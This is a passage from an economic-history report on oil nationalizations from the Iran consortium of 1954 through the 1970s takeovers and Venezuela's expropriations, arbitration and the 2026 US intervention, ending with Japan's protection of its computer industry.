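| Anglo-Iranian (renamed British Petroleum that year) | 40% |
| Royal Dutch Shell | 14% |
| Jersey Standard | 8% |
| Standard Oil of California | 8% |
| Socony-Vacuum (later Mobil) | 8% |
| Texas Company (Texaco) | 8% |
| Gulf Oil | 8% |
| Compagnie Française des Pétroles (now Total) | 6% |

In 1955 the five American companies each gave up one percentage point of the consortium's shares to a group of smaller American firms. The accounting firm Price Waterhouse decided which applicants had the money to join, and Miller suggests this vetting as a model for international regulation. Iran agreed to pay Anglo-Iranian £25 million, and the other members of the consortium were to pay Anglo-Iranian about $600 million for their shares.

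### Why Mexico kept its oil

Other countries' oil could replace both Mexico's and Iran's. Mexico supplied only 2.1% of Britain's oil imports in 1938, and world supply was plentiful. Oil from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia later allowed Britain to boycott Iran. Easy replacement alone therefore cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Mexico had a growing home market and needed foreign sales less, while Iran exported almost all its oil and had hardly any tankers.

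World politics also favored Mexico. Roosevelt worried that too much pressure would drive it toward Germany, and once war came he wanted friendly neighbors more than a good settlement for Jersey Standard. In Iran, fear of a rival power first led Truman to oppose a British invasion and later led Eisenhower to support a coup, because he thought economic collapse might bring Iran's communists to power. The boycott that Britain had started caused much of that collapse.

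Iran was also an easier target for the United States than Mexico. The shah could dismiss Mossadegh with some claim to legality, and part of the army would support him. Britain, which had lost a much more valuable property than the Americans lost in Mexico, was eager to help. A covert operation required far fewer resources than occupying Abadan.

Even so, Britain did not get its old position back. Before 1951 Anglo-Iranian had kept about three quarters of its combined earnings with Iran from the oil. After 1954 its 40% share of the companies' half came to a fifth of the profits, plus what its partners paid for their stakes. American companies, which had owned none of Iran's oil, now also held 40%. Iran's share had roughly doubled, to the half that Anglo-Iranian had offered before the seizure. The consortium ran the industry until Iran took over in 1973.

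## The oil nationalizations of the 1970s

When Iran took back its oil industry from the consortium in 1973, the companies did not boycott it and no foreign government organized a coup. Algeria, Libya and Iraq had already seized foreign oil property, and by 1980 Kuwait, Venezuela and Saudi Arabia had taken full ownership of their oil industries. The biggest losers were the "seven sisters", as the oil trade called the seven companies that had shared Iran's oil since 1954: Exxon (formerly Jersey Standard), Mobil, Texaco, Gulf, Standard Oil of California, British Petroleum (BP) and Shell.

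### The takeovers

Few governments took everything at once.

| Country | Date | What the state took |
|---|---|---|
| Algeria | February 1971 | 51% of the French oil companies' holdings, and all natural gas and pipelines |
| Libya | December 1971 | All of BP's holdings |
| Iraq | June 1972 | The Iraq Petroleum Company's northern fields (the last foreign shares in the south followed in 1975) |
| Saudi Arabia, Abu Dhabi, Qatar | 1973 | 25%, under "participation" agreements |
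| Iran | 1973 | Control of the fields and refinery that the consortium ran |
| Libya | 1973–74 | 51% of most remaining companies, then all of several |
| Kuwait | 1974–75 | 60%, then the other 40% |
| Saudi Arabia | 1974–80 | 60% of the producing company, Aramco, then all of it |
| Venezuela | January 1976 | The whole industry |

Libya's first seizure was of BP's fields, mainly to punish Britain after Iran occupied three islands in the Persian Gulf as British forces left the region. BP threatened to sue anyone who bought the oil, as Anglo-Iranian had done twenty years earlier, but Libya still found buyers.

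Saudi Arabia's oil minister, Ahmed Zaki Yamani, offered the companies a milder alternative that he called participation. The host state would buy part of the producing company and increase its share in stages. In late 1972 the companies agreed to sell 25%, rising to 51% in the early 1980s. The timetable soon collapsed, as Libya took 51% of most companies in 1973 and oil prices jumped, making a 25% share look small. Abu Dhabi raised its share to 60% and left the rest to the foreign companies.

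Iran had owned its oil on paper since 1951. According to ISEP, an energy policy research group at Johns Hopkins University, the shah accepted higher taxes from the oil companies in 1971 as a fair deal, then learned that they had promised Saudi Arabia, Iraq and the Emirates better terms. He demanded a new arrangement, and in 1973 he took over the operations.

Saudi Arabia was the last member of the Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) to finish nationalizing its oil industry. Mahdavi (2014), in *Why do leaders nationalize the oil industry?*, links this to how oil profits were divided before 1950. The Saudi and American sides received nearly equal amounts, whereas Britain received much more than Iran. This explanation fits both countries, but two cases can't rule out others, such as Saudi Arabia's reliance on American arms.

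### The obsolescing bargain

Raymond Vernon, a Harvard economist, gave the standard explanation in 1971, which he called the "obsolescing bargain". Before a company drills, it has most of the bargaining power. The host government has land that may contain no oil, and it lacks the money and engineers to find out. The company can drill in another country instead and bears the loss if the well is dry, so it obtains a long concession on generous terms. If it strikes oil, the risk disappears but the terms remain, and the government begins to resent them.

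Once an oil company has spent its money on wells and pipelines that it cannot move, it will keep pumping as long as the oil earns more than the running costs. The government can therefore raise taxes several times before the company would rather leave. Meanwhile, local engineers learn the work, and eventually the company has little to offer that the government cannot do itself or buy elsewhere. This process depends on the host country catching up. The country might never be able to do without a company that kept supplying something it could not learn to make, such as the AI that runs a factory.

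Figures from the Persian Gulf fit Vernon's account. *Competition and Monopoly in World Oil Markets* (Mancke 1981) reports that a barrel cost buyers $1.00 to $1.10 at Gulf ports in 1969. The host government received 80 to 90 cents of that, and the company's profit after costs was probably less than ten cents. Host governments therefore collected most of the revenue before they owned the wells, whereas Iran's share in the late 1940s had been about a quarter.

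Mancke concludes that the companies had little market power left by the late 1960s, but Sampson, in *The Seven Sisters*, describes them as still dominant, with most of them earning a higher rate of return in 1966 than in 1960. Both could be right, because a small profit per barrel adds up when sales grow quickly.

Some exporting countries gained skills quickly. In 1962 Algeria's oil industry employed 9 Algerian managers and engineers and 562 foreign ones. By 1971 it employed 970 Algerians and 381 foreigners in those jobs. According to Mancke, exporting countries also learned that an international oil company was in effect a general contractor that sold exploration, drilling and production as a package, and that specialist firms would sell the parts separately for less.

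Vernon's theory explains why governments could take over oil operations, but it explains less well why so many did so within five years, since the companies had drilled their wells in Iran and Venezuela decades earlier. Andersson and Brännäs (1991), in *Modelling and Estimation of Nationalizations and Investment Flows in Less Developed Countries*, note that the theory seemed right in the early 1970s, but that nationalizations became less frequent from the middle of the decade and researchers could not establish what caused nationalizations. The state of the oil market around 1970 helps explain the timing.

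### Independents and a tight market

During the 1950s and 1960s, smaller oil companies, known as independents, offered host governments better terms to get into the business. Libya sold exploration rights to the highest bidder, and Occidental Petroleum, then a small American firm, outbid the seven sisters and found large amounts of oil. Occidental had almost no other oil abroad, which made it easier for Libya to pressure than Exxon. When Libya ordered it to cut production in 1970, it agreed within months to pay more, and the other companies in Libya then had to follow.

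Buyers were also running out of alternatives. American oil output began to fall after 1970. Clark calculates in *The owners of the world's petroleum resources* that American reserves would have lasted 12.8 years at the 1960 rate of production but only 9.4 years at the 1969 rate. American oil imports rose from 91,000 metric tons a day in 1960 to 237,000 in 1972.

When Saudi Arabia stopped its exports during the Arab-Israeli war of 1967, the oil companies bought oil elsewhere, as *The Role of Expropriation* (1981) points out. In October 1973, during another Arab-Israeli war, Arab producers cut output and embargoed the United States. This time the companies had no spare supply to turn to. The posted price of Gulf oil, on which host governments based their taxes, rose from $3.07 a barrel to $11.65 by April 1974.

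### Imitation

Stephen Kobrin, a scholar of international business, argued in 1985 that oil nationalizations spread from country to country in a domino effect. Mahdavi reports that Kobrin's statistical tests supported this cumulative effect for 1970 to 1984. Each takeover made the next one safer, because the companies and their home governments could not punish every country.

The boycott of Iran in 1951 relied on extra oil from Kuwait and Saudi Arabia. In the 1970s those two countries were taking over their own oil industries, so a boycott of one producer would only have sent buyers to another that was doing the same.

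Mahdavi extended the test to 62 oil-producing countries between 1945 and 2005. He dated each nationalization to the year the state set up a majority-owned oil company, and estimated how its likelihood changed with oil prices, political institutions, OPEC membership and the number of nationalizations in the previous year. Countries were more likely to nationalize after others had, and neighbors influenced them more than distant countries did. The effect was strongest after one year and had mostly disappeared after two.

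The predicted chance that a country would nationalize in a given year also rose with oil prices, from about 1% at the average price to 4% at an unusually high price (three standard deviations above average). For Qatar, an OPEC member, the estimate rose from 35% in 1973 to 62% in 1974.

Mahdavi dates a nationalization by the founding of a state oil company, which makes his results harder to apply to the 1970s. Iraq founded its company in 1964, so its 1972 seizure of the Iraq Petroleum Company does not count in his data. He controls for prices and OPEC membership, but governments in the same region faced the same market and met at the same OPEC conferences, so some of what looks like imitation may be a common response to events.

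Guriev, Kolotilin and Sonin (2011), in *Determinants of Nationalization in the Oil Sector*, also find that governments were more likely to nationalize when oil prices were high and political institutions were weak. *Oil nationalisations as protracted affairs*, a study of Venezuela, suggests a less direct link to prices. It argues that from 1958, seventeen years before the transfer was complete, foreign companies there expected to lose their property. Its evidence is the gap between the oil price and the cost of extracting another barrel, which suggests that after 1958 the companies were planning much less far ahead.

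A company that expects to lose an oil field has reason to pump faster and explore less. If the companies in Venezuela behaved that way, the threat of expropriation reduced investment long before the state took anything. High oil prices may have determined when governments acted, but they don't explain why the companies had expected nationalization for so long.

### Losing the wells but not all the oil

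The seven sisters' share of oil production had already fallen before the nationalizations. Mancke puts their share of output outside North America and the communist countries at about 98% in 1950 and 76% in the first half of 1969. Sampson, using the economist Edith Penrose's figures for the same area, reports that it rose from 72% in 1960 to 76% in 1966. If the two series are comparable, the seven sisters lost share to the independents in the 1950s and lost no more in the 1960s.

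Stephen Zorn and Michael Tanzer, consultants writing for MERIP (the Middle East Research and Information Project), give shares of oil output for the 1970s that include North America. They call their 1970 and 1981 figures "worldwide", but the figures almost certainly leave out communist countries, since they show private companies owning 94% of output in 1970.

| Year | What the figure covers | Seven sisters' share |
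|---|---|---|
| 1950 | Output outside North America and the communist countries | 98% |
| 1966 | Output outside North America and the communist countries | 76% |
| 1970 | Non-communist output that they owned | 61% |
| 1981 | Non-communist output that they owned | 22% |
| 1982 | Non-communist output that they owned or bought back from host states | 37% |

Comparing the 76% with the 37% would exaggerate the fall, because the earlier figure leaves out North America, and the seven controlled only a third of American production. Buy-back oil, which accounted for 15 of the 37 points in 1982, was crude that the companies bought from the states that now owned the fields. Many had kept the right to buy it when they gave up ownership. The share of oil that the seven owned therefore fell by 39 points, but the share they could supply fell by only about 24.

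The international companies lost more of the world oil trade toward the end of the decade. Mancke quotes the oil consultant Walter Levy, who put their share at 78% in 1974 and 44% in 1979. Iran's revolution made supplies scarce, and governments bought oil directly from other governments. Another MERIP article estimates that such deals made up 37% of sales by nine OPEC members in 1980, up from 16% in 1977. By 1982 these deals had dropped almost to their 1978 level, because prices were falling and buyers could do better on the open market.

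*Nationalizing Oil in the 1970s* reports that state oil companies produced and marketed well over half the crude oil for sale on world markets by 1980. It argues that they succeeded because sovereign control of the reserves mattered more than the private companies' skills and capital. However, the private companies kept their lead in refining and retail sales. Zorn and Tanzer found that less than 8% of the non-communist world's refining capacity was in OPEC countries in the early 1980s.

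The companies also stayed profitable. The five American sisters earned $3.8 billion in 1972 and $9.1 billion in 1982, about a seventh of the profits of the 500 largest American industrial firms in both years. Adjusted for American consumer prices, their profits were roughly flat. But 1982 was a poor year for oil companies. In 1980 the fifteen largest American ones earned $25.5 billion, more than double their 1974 total.

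By raising oil prices, the host governments also increased the value of the oil the companies still owned outside OPEC. By the end of the 1970s the companies made nearly $10 a barrel at Prudhoe Bay in Alaska, which Zorn and Tanzer put at ten to twenty times their profit on a barrel from the Middle East.

### Why no consumer state sent troops

American officials discussed using force in response to an embargo, but not over ownership of the wells. In a January 1975 interview with *Business Week*, Secretary of State Henry Kissinger distinguished a dispute over prices from the "strangulation" of the industrial world, and would not rule out force in the second case. On January 21 a reporter asked President Ford whether he would bypass Congress in such a case, and Ford promised to follow the full constitutional process. That month, in *Commentary*, the political scientist Robert Tucker argued that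 a government need not exhaust every other remedy before using force.

Congress then asked for a study of whether an invasion could succeed. The Congressional Research Service's *Oil Fields as Military Objectives* (1975) concluded that American forces would have to do five things:

- capture the oil installations intact
- hold them for weeks, months or years
- repair damage quickly
- run the industry without its owners' help
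- protect the tankers and supply ships

The researchers doubted that the United States could manage the first four even if sabotage were the only serious threat. It had too few paratroopers to seize every site at once, and troops sent by ship would arrive too late. Frank Jungers, Aramco's chairman, estimated that wrecking Saudi installations could put a quarter of the world's oil exports out of action for at least two years. The researchers thought this might be too pessimistic, since nobody had seen signs of preparations for sabotage in the Gulf fields. Holding the fields would still have tied down two to four divisions for a long time, and the government might have had to draft American civilians to work there. Soviet troops might also have intervened.

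The United States needed the oil less than its allies did. It imported 37% of the oil it used in 1974. An embargo by every Arab producer would have cut its oil supply by 5%, and a complete OPEC embargo would have cut it by 20%, or 9% of all its energy. Japan and most of Western Europe imported nearly all their oil but did not have the forces to seize it. In an invasion, the United States would therefore have taken on most of the danger for countries that might not have joined in.

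The experience of October 1973 suggested that NATO allies wouldn't support an American invasion of oil-producing countries. According to The National Interest's *The Time America Almost Invaded OPEC*, every ally except Portugal had denied the United States overflight rights. The article adds that a long occupation might have required bringing back the draft soon after Vietnam.

American law and diplomacy offered little support either. The United Nations limited its definition of aggression to the first use of armed force, and the United States had condemned Japan for going to war over resources after an American embargo. Willner's *The 1975 congressional feasibility study on "Oil fields as military objectives"* nonetheless describes serious American contingency planning in the years after the Arab oil embargo. Defense Secretary James Schlesinger was told in a note attached to a Navy memorandum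 that the Strait of Hormuz was harder to block than he had heard (U.S. Department of State, *Paper Prepared in the Department of the Navy*).

Milder pressure had also failed recently. Exxon's subsidiary in Peru had quarreled with the government for decades, and starting in 1964 the State Department withheld aid for two years to help the company. According to Sampson, the dispute helped provoke the military coup of 1968, after which the new rulers nationalized the company's property.

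The consumer states had little reason to fight over the takeovers themselves. Oil kept flowing, much of it through the same companies, and most host governments paid some compensation. The producers also had reason to stay on good terms with their customers, since they needed the revenue and, in the Middle East, American weapons.

### Output or rent

The takeovers could directly reduce America's share of world income but not its share of world output, and at 1969 prices the income at stake was small. If the companies kept about 15 cents a barrel after paying the host country, they would have received about $1.1 billion a year on 20 million barrels a day, roughly OPEC's output at the time. That was about 0.1% of American national income, before deducting production costs or the British and Dutch companies' share.

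The rise in prices moved far more money. The United States imported 6.1 million barrels a day in 1974, so an increase of $8.58 a barrel would have cost it about $19 billion a year, or 1.2% of its output. This is approximate because not all buyers paid the posted price. Mancke calculates that by 1980 an American family of four spent about $1,400 a year on its share of imported oil. For the whole population that comes to roughly $80 billion, or 2.8% of output, although some of it would have been spent on oil imports even without the price rise.

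Host states could raise oil prices without owning the industry. In October 1973 the Gulf states set the price themselves, while Saudi Arabia still owned only 25% of Aramco. They were able to because they could order production cuts and the market had no spare supply. Ownership gave them the profit that taxes had not already captured and more say over who bought the oil.

America's share of world output fell from about 36% in 1970 to 25% in 1980 at market exchange rates. Most of the fall had little to do with oil, since the dollar lost much of its value against the German mark and the Japanese yen, which made output there worth more in dollars. Standard estimates that adjust for price differences between countries put the American share at about 22% in 1970 and 21% in 1980. Japan and Western Europe depended more on imported oil than the United States did, so if expensive oil had mainly shifted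 output away from oil-consuming countries, they should have lost ground to the United States.

Expensive oil contributed to recessions that temporarily lowered output in rich countries, though economists disagree about how much. Higher prices alone also raised the producers' share of world output, measured at current prices. Saudi Arabia's share rose from roughly 0.2% in 1970 to 1.5% in 1980, when its oil was worth about thirty times as much. This was mostly rent, meaning income above the cost of extracting the oil.

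Much of the money returned to the consuming countries. Zorn and Tanzer describe how oil states spent it on imported luxury goods and overpriced construction contracts with Western firms, and deposited much of the rest in Western banks. They put Saudi Arabia's accumulated surplus at $487 billion, enough to buy Exxon at twice its market value with most of it left over. That figure is close to total Saudi oil revenue for the decade, so it probably includes money already spent. But even a fraction of it would have paid for a large share of the Western oil industry.

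It is less clear why the oil states left so much in bank deposits. They may have feared that Western governments would confiscate refineries or tankers in a future conflict. Zorn and Tanzer doubt this, since bank deposits were exposed to the same danger. In November 1979, after Iranian students took American diplomats hostage, President Carter froze about $12 billion of Iranian assets. The oil states had taken control of foreign property at home, but in the process they had placed much of their wealth within reach of foreign governments.

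Higher prices also funded new oil production elsewhere. Investment by the 26 largest oil companies rose from $25 billion in 1972 to almost $82 billion in 1979, much of it in the United States and the North Sea. A barrel from the British North Sea cost $7.50 on average to produce, far too much to be profitable at 1969 prices. British output increased ninefold between 1976 and 1982. Mexico's state company raised its output sixfold between 1973 and 1982.

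OPEC's share of the non-communist oil market fell from 67.4% in 1976 to 44.6% in 1982, while recession and conservation also reduced demand for oil. OPEC cut its price from $34 to $29 a barrel in 1983. Some of the governments that had nationalized their oil industries in the 1970s soon offered foreign companies better terms to return.

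## Venezuela since 2007: expropriation and its long aftermath

Venezuela nationalized its oil industry in 1976, but by the 1990s it was inviting foreign companies back. It wanted help with the Orinoco Belt, where the oil is so thick that a plant called an upgrader has to turn it into lighter crude. The Elcano Royal Institute explains that the state oil company, Petróleos de Venezuela (PDVSA), could easily extract this oil but would have struggled to convert it. Foreign companies built four projects there and paid very low royalties.

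Hugo Chávez, a socialist who became president in 1999, thought the terms were far too generous. Rising oil prices after 2003 made his government's share look smaller and left it less dependent on foreign money. The companies had finished the upgraders by then and could not move them, so the dispute fits Vernon's obsolescing bargain well.

### What Venezuela took

In 2007 Chávez gave the six foreign owners until June 26 to accept new contracts granting PDVSA at least 60% of each project. He said he would take over the fields whether or not they agreed, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Exxon, Conoco drop Venezuela oil projects*.

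| Project | Foreign owners | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Petrozuata | ConocoPhillips | Conoco left and PDVSA took full ownership |
| Ameriven | ConocoPhillips, Chevron | Conoco left, Chevron stayed with a minority share |
| Cerro Negro | ExxonMobil, BP | Exxon left, BP stayed with a minority share |
| Sincor | Total, Statoil | Both stayed with minority shares |

The two companies that left also lost smaller projects elsewhere in the country. The US government responded mildly, with the State Department calling on Chávez to pay a fair price.

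The companies had invested more than $17 billion in the four projects, which were worth about $30 billion by 2007, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Venezuela takes operational control of Orinoco oil fields*. Venezuela indicated that it might pay only the amount invested, partly in oil and tax forgiveness. Although the difference mattered a great deal to the companies, it mattered very little to the American economy. Even if Americans had owned all four projects and earned 10% a year on the $30 billion, losing them would have reduced American national income by $3 billion a year, or about 0.02%.

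### How a company sues a state

In 1938 the American oil companies in Mexico had to rely on their government to press their claims. Since then, states have signed thousands of investment treaties, in which each state promises to treat the other's investors fairly and to pay for anything it expropriates. Most let an investor sue the state directly before an arbitration tribunal, which usually has three members, one chosen by each side and a president chosen jointly. Many cases go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes (ICSID), part of the World Bank.

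An investor can sue only under a treaty that covers it. The United States had no investment treaty with Venezuela, but the Netherlands did. Conoco therefore sued through three Dutch subsidiaries, according to the case record *ConocoPhillips v. Venezuela* from UNCTAD, the United Nations trade body. Exxon had placed its Venezuelan holdings under a Dutch company after Venezuela began raising royalties. In 2010 the tribunal in its case accepted this arrangement for disputes that arose after the restructuring, but not for earlier ones.

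The Dutch treaty required compensation at market value, measured before the threat of expropriation became public. Tribunals often value a producing oil project by estimating its future income and discounting it, because money that arrives later, or may not arrive, is worth less today. The discount rate can matter more than the oil price. An income of $1 billion a year for 25 years is worth $9.1 billion at a rate of 10% but $4.9 billion at 20%. States argue that the rate should be high because investing in their countries is risky. Investors reply that a state's record of seizing property should not reduce what it has to pay.

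Exxon's tribunal used an 18% discount rate and awarded about $1.6 billion in 2014. A review committee annulled much of the award in 2017 because the tribunal had not properly justified ignoring a clause that capped compensation. A second tribunal awarded about $985 million in 2023, according to *ExxonMobil Eyes Return to Venezuela Under Post-US-Bombing Hydrocarbons Framework* in the Orinoco Tribune, an outlet sympathetic to Chávez's movement. Conoco won much more, about $8.7 billion in 2019. Its tribunal found that Venezuela had not negotiated compensation in good faith, and it valued the projects as of the date of the award.

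### From a gold mine to an American refiner

The Canadian company Crystallex held a contract to develop Las Cristinas, a large Venezuelan gold deposit. Venezuela canceled the contract in 2011, and Crystallex brought a claim under the treaty between Canada and Venezuela. The mine had never produced anything, so the tribunal did not rely on forecasts of its income. Instead, it averaged two estimates, one based on Crystallex's share price before the dispute and the other on the market value of similar companies. In 2016 it awarded Crystallex $1.2 billion plus interest, which the company had difficulty collecting.

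Venezuela did not pay. An American court turned the award into an ordinary judgment in 2017, but American law generally lets creditors seize a foreign state's property only if the state uses it for business. Venezuela's most valuable property in the United States was Citgo, a large refining company. It belonged to PDVSA, which is legally separate from the state and had not expropriated the mine.

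In 2018 Judge Leonard Stark in Delaware agreed with Crystallex that PDVSA was Venezuela's "alter ego", meaning that the government controlled it so completely that it was liable for the government's debts. Crystallex could therefore claim PDVSA's shares in PDV Holding, Citgo's parent. Venezuela paid Crystallex about $425 million that year and then stopped. More than a dozen other creditors, including Conoco, joined the case, and together they claim about $19 billion.

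In November 2025 Stark approved the sale of PDV Holding for $5.9 billion to Amber Energy, an affiliate of the investment firm Elliott. The price would cover less than a third of the claims. Gold Reserve had bid more, but PDVSA had pledged 50.1% of the shares to bondholders, and only Amber had reached a settlement with most of them. The law firm Steptoe's *Crystallex Saga Continues* (2026) describes the decision as a bet on whether the bonds were valid. A federal appeals court upheld the bonds on October 27, 2026.

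The sale still has not closed. Another appeals court heard Venezuela's challenge to it in October and has yet to rule, and Amber's deal with the bondholders ends if the sale does not close by April 2027. Even if the challenge fails, the sale needs a license from the Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), the US Treasury office that runs sanctions. In February, BIC Magazine's *Citgo struggles with long-term direction as sale process remains frozen* carried a Reuters report that the State Department was a main obstacle to the sale, while the Treasury, Commerce and Energy departments wanted it to proceed. The US government therefore decides whether Crystallex, which filed its claim fifteen years ago, gets the rest of its money.

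### Why oil output collapsed

Venezuela produced 3.1 million barrels of oil a day in 1998 and 1.2 million in October 2026, according to official figures in Infobae's *La producción petrolera de Venezuela mantiene el crecimiento* (2026). The figures below for 2007 to 2020 are rounded independent estimates, which tend to be lower than the official ones.

| Date | Million barrels a day |
|---|---|
| 1998 | 3.1 |
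| 2007 | 2.4 |
| 2015 | 2.4 |
| 2017 | 1.9 |
| 2018 | 1.35 |
| 2020 | 0.5 |
| January 2026 | 0.92 |
| October 2026 | 1.22 |

Oil production had already fallen before the Orinoco takeovers of 2007, partly because Venezuela had agreed to cuts with OPEC and partly because of politics. In late 2002 PDVSA's managers and staff joined a strike to force Chávez out, and he dismissed about half the company's workforce. The Elcano Royal Institute treats the dismissals as a cause of PDVSA's weakness separate from oil nationalism.

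Venezuela's oil output was flat between 2007 and 2015, even though oil cost around $100 a barrel for several of those years. Canada's oil sands, which also yield very heavy crude, roughly doubled their output over the same period. Some of the gap probably reflects investment that Exxon, Conoco and others would have made in Venezuela without the expropriations. By 2009 Chávez was inviting foreign companies into new Orinoco blocks as minority partners, and Venezuela projected 2.1 million barrels a day from them, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Foreign investment*. The country's total output never rose by close to that much.

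The new partners depended on PDVSA, which was short of money because the government spent the company's earnings on social programs. PDVSA failed for years to pay its share of the costs of its joint ventures with Chevron. Chevron expects to recover the resulting debt in early 2027, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *Chevron espera recuperar toda su deuda en Venezuela a principios de 2027*. India's ONGC Videsh is still trying to collect nearly $500 million in dividends. Mismanagement and expropriation are hard to separate here, because the takeovers put PDVSA in charge of projects that it then failed to fund.

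The oil price fell by more than half from 2014 to 2016, and Venezuelan output dropped by half a million barrels a day between 2015 and 2017. Most other producers faced the same prices without a comparable drop in output, so the low price mainly exposed how little PDVSA had spent on its fields.

American sanctions came later. In August 2017 the United States restricted lending to PDVSA, and in January 2019, after an election it did not recognize, it blocked most trade with the company. Economists disagree about how much the 2017 restrictions reduced oil output. Francisco Rodríguez noted that Venezuelan and Colombian output had been falling together until the restrictions, then Venezuela's fell much faster. Critics replied that Venezuela's decline was already speeding up, that lenders were already avoiding PDVSA, and that a general with no oil experience took over the company in November 2017.

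The effect of the 2019 sanctions is clearer. Oil output fell from about 1.1 million barrels a day when they began to 0.5 million in 2020, although the pandemic also reduced demand that year. That drop is about a third of the total fall since 2015. Sanctions also held back the recovery, but most of the decline came before them.

### What the United States did in January 2026

From September 2025 to the start of January, American forces killed 116 people in attacks on boats that they said carried drugs. In December President Trump announced a blockade of sanctioned oil tankers. On January 3, 2026, American forces attacked Caracas and captured Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, and his wife, whom prosecutors in New York had charged with drug offenses. No Americans died, according to Trump's *Statement on U.S. Action in Venezuela* (2026). The Orinoco Tribune reports that more than 100 people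 died on the other side, including 32 Cubans.

Trump said the United States would "run the country" until a transition, but it recognized Maduro's vice president, Delcy Rodríguez, as interim leader, and Chávez's movement kept control of parliament. Within a month, parliament had passed an oil law giving private companies more control over their projects, and the US Treasury had licensed American companies to buy and ship Venezuelan oil (Free Malaysia Today's *US eases sanctions on Venezuelan oil industry* (2026)).

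Financial Express' *OVL seeks $500-mn Venezuela dividend payout in cash or crude* (2026) reports that in August Venezuela granted a US-backed company, North American Blue Energy Partners, 100-year concessions over 17 fields with about 65 billion barrels. That is about a fifth of the country's reserves, and the Pentagon owns 35% of the company. Chávez had taken control of four projects, but his successors have signed over far more to foreigners, and for much longer.

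Oil output rose by 32% between January and October, though some of the increase was recovery from the blockade. Large new investments have come more slowly. Trump asked the oil companies to spend at least $100 billion. Exxon's chief executive, Darren Woods, called the country "uninvestable" in January, and in November the company signed a nonbinding memorandum. Chevron has been reluctant to bring in new capital until Venezuela lowers its taxes.

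### Did the expropriation cause the attack?

Trump said on January 3 that Venezuela's socialist government had stolen an oil industry built by Americans. Six days later he told oil executives that "we're taking back what was taken from us", according to the official transcript in GovInfo's *Remarks During a Meeting With Executives of Oil and Gas Companies* (2026). His adviser Stephen Miller had made the complaint in almost the same words in mid-December, before the attack, as Rogero (2026) reports in *'Theft of American property' Legal experts reject claim*. The complaint had some basis, since Exxon and Conoco were still waiting for most of their money. But the oil in the ground had always belonged to the Venezuelan state, and Venezuela owed the companies compensation, in amounts the tribunals had already set.

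The takings are unlikely to have caused the attack, because it came more than eighteen years later. That gap includes Trump's whole first term, when he imposed sanctions over an election. American policy since the attack also does little for the companies that lost property. OFAC's *General License No. 52C*, issued in September, does not let anyone enforce an arbitration award against PDVSA's property. An executive order protects Venezuelan oil revenue held in US Treasury accounts from creditors. The 100-year concessions went to a new company. If Washington had mainly wanted to compensate Conoco, it could have licensed the Citgo sale without attacking Venezuela.

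Officials also gave several reasons unrelated to the takings. For months the main one was drugs. At the January 9 meeting, Vice President J.D. Vance cited drugs and keeping a great energy reserve out of adversaries' hands, and Trump claimed that China or Russia would otherwise have moved in. Oil clearly mattered to Trump, who mentioned it more than a dozen times at his January 3 press conference, by Rogero's count. But a president who wanted access to the world's largest reserves would have wanted it even if Chávez had expropriated no one.

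The expropriation probably contributed indirectly. It drove out two of the largest American oil companies, so Washington had less to lose from sanctions and more to gain from a change of government. It also gave Trump a simple way to present the seizure of a foreign leader as the recovery of American property. Public statements cannot establish his motives, but the evidence suggests that the expropriation was more a justification for the seizure than a cause of it.

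## Japan, Brazil and China: three protected computing industries

Japan, Brazil and China kept American computing companies out or admitted them on conditions, so they had much less foreign property to seize than Venezuela had in its oil industry. The danger was falling behind, because computers improve every year and a country that refuses the best ones may pay more for worse machines. That happened in Brazil, while Japan and China built companies that could beat American ones in their domestic markets.

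### Japan: patents without takeovers

Japan adopted its controls while American forces still occupied the country. The Foreign Exchange Law of December 1949 banned foreign exchange and capital transactions unless the government made an exception, according to the Ministry of Finance's *History of the Liberalization of Foreign Direct Investment in Japan*. The controls protected industry and also rationed foreign currency, because Japan was short of dollars.

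Japan's *Law concerning Foreign Investment* (1950) required a commission to approve each purchase of shares by a foreigner. As a rule, the purchase had to add to the company's assets or bring foreign currency into Japan. Contracts to license foreign technology for more than a year also needed approval, and the commission published a list of the technologies it wanted. Approved investors could send their earnings home. From 1957, some investors could skip approval by agreeing not to take money out of Japan, and a number of wholly foreign-owned companies started that way.

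IBM already had a Japanese subsidiary, but it needed approval to send royalties to its parent and began seeking it in 1956. The Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI), which ran industrial policy, wanted IBM to license its patents to Japanese manufacturers, and IBM refused. They reached a settlement in late 1960 that let IBM keep its subsidiary. The IPSJ Computer Museum's *Japanese computer manufacturers reach basic patent agreement with IBM* (2020) reports that Japanese makers could use IBM's current and future patents for five years, paying IBM royalties of 5% on machines and 1% on components.

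*Unintended consequences of industrial policy* (Shimamoto, 2021) reports that IBM agreed to delay manufacturing in Japan for two years. The company therefore did not start producing its popular 1401 computer there until 1963, and MITI did what it could to keep out imported 1401s. Several Japanese firms used the delay to buy technology from IBM's American competitors.

MITI first proposed merging the Japanese computer makers into one state-sponsored company. When they refused, it supported joint research and a rental company instead. IBM rented out its machines, which required more cash than its Japanese rivals had. In 1961 seven Japanese makers set up the Japan Electronic Computer Company (JECC) to buy their computers and rent them to customers. *Fujitsu Limited*, a company history, reports that JECC had unlimited low-interest government loans and that Japanese computer sales tripled within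 a year. The makers still bore the risk of a bad machine, because they had to buy back any computer that a customer returned. Anchordoguy (1988), in *Mastering the market*, estimates that government offices also took about a quarter of Japanese-made computers in the 1960s.

Domestic computers outsold foreign ones in Japan from 1968. By then the government had begun opening the economy to foreign owners one group of industries at a time. Nikkei Research's *Japan’s Experience with its Liberalization of Foreign Direct Investment and Insights Derived* (2005) counts the industries opened.

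| Year | Industries open to 50% foreign ownership | Industries open to 100% foreign ownership |
|---|---|---|
| 1967 | 33 | 17 |
| 1969 | 160 | 44 |
| 1970 | 447 | 77 |
| 1971 | All but a short list | 228 |
| 1973 | A few exceptions | Nearly all, with computers and 16 others to follow |

In 1970 NZPA-Reuter's *Move by Japan* reported foreign businesses' complaints that Japan still preferred joint ventures split equally with a local partner, and that other rules made many of the openings almost worthless. The automatic approvals introduced in 1967 covered only newly founded companies, so they did not help foreigners who wanted to take over existing ones. The government also encouraged Japanese companies to place their shares with friendly, long-term owners.

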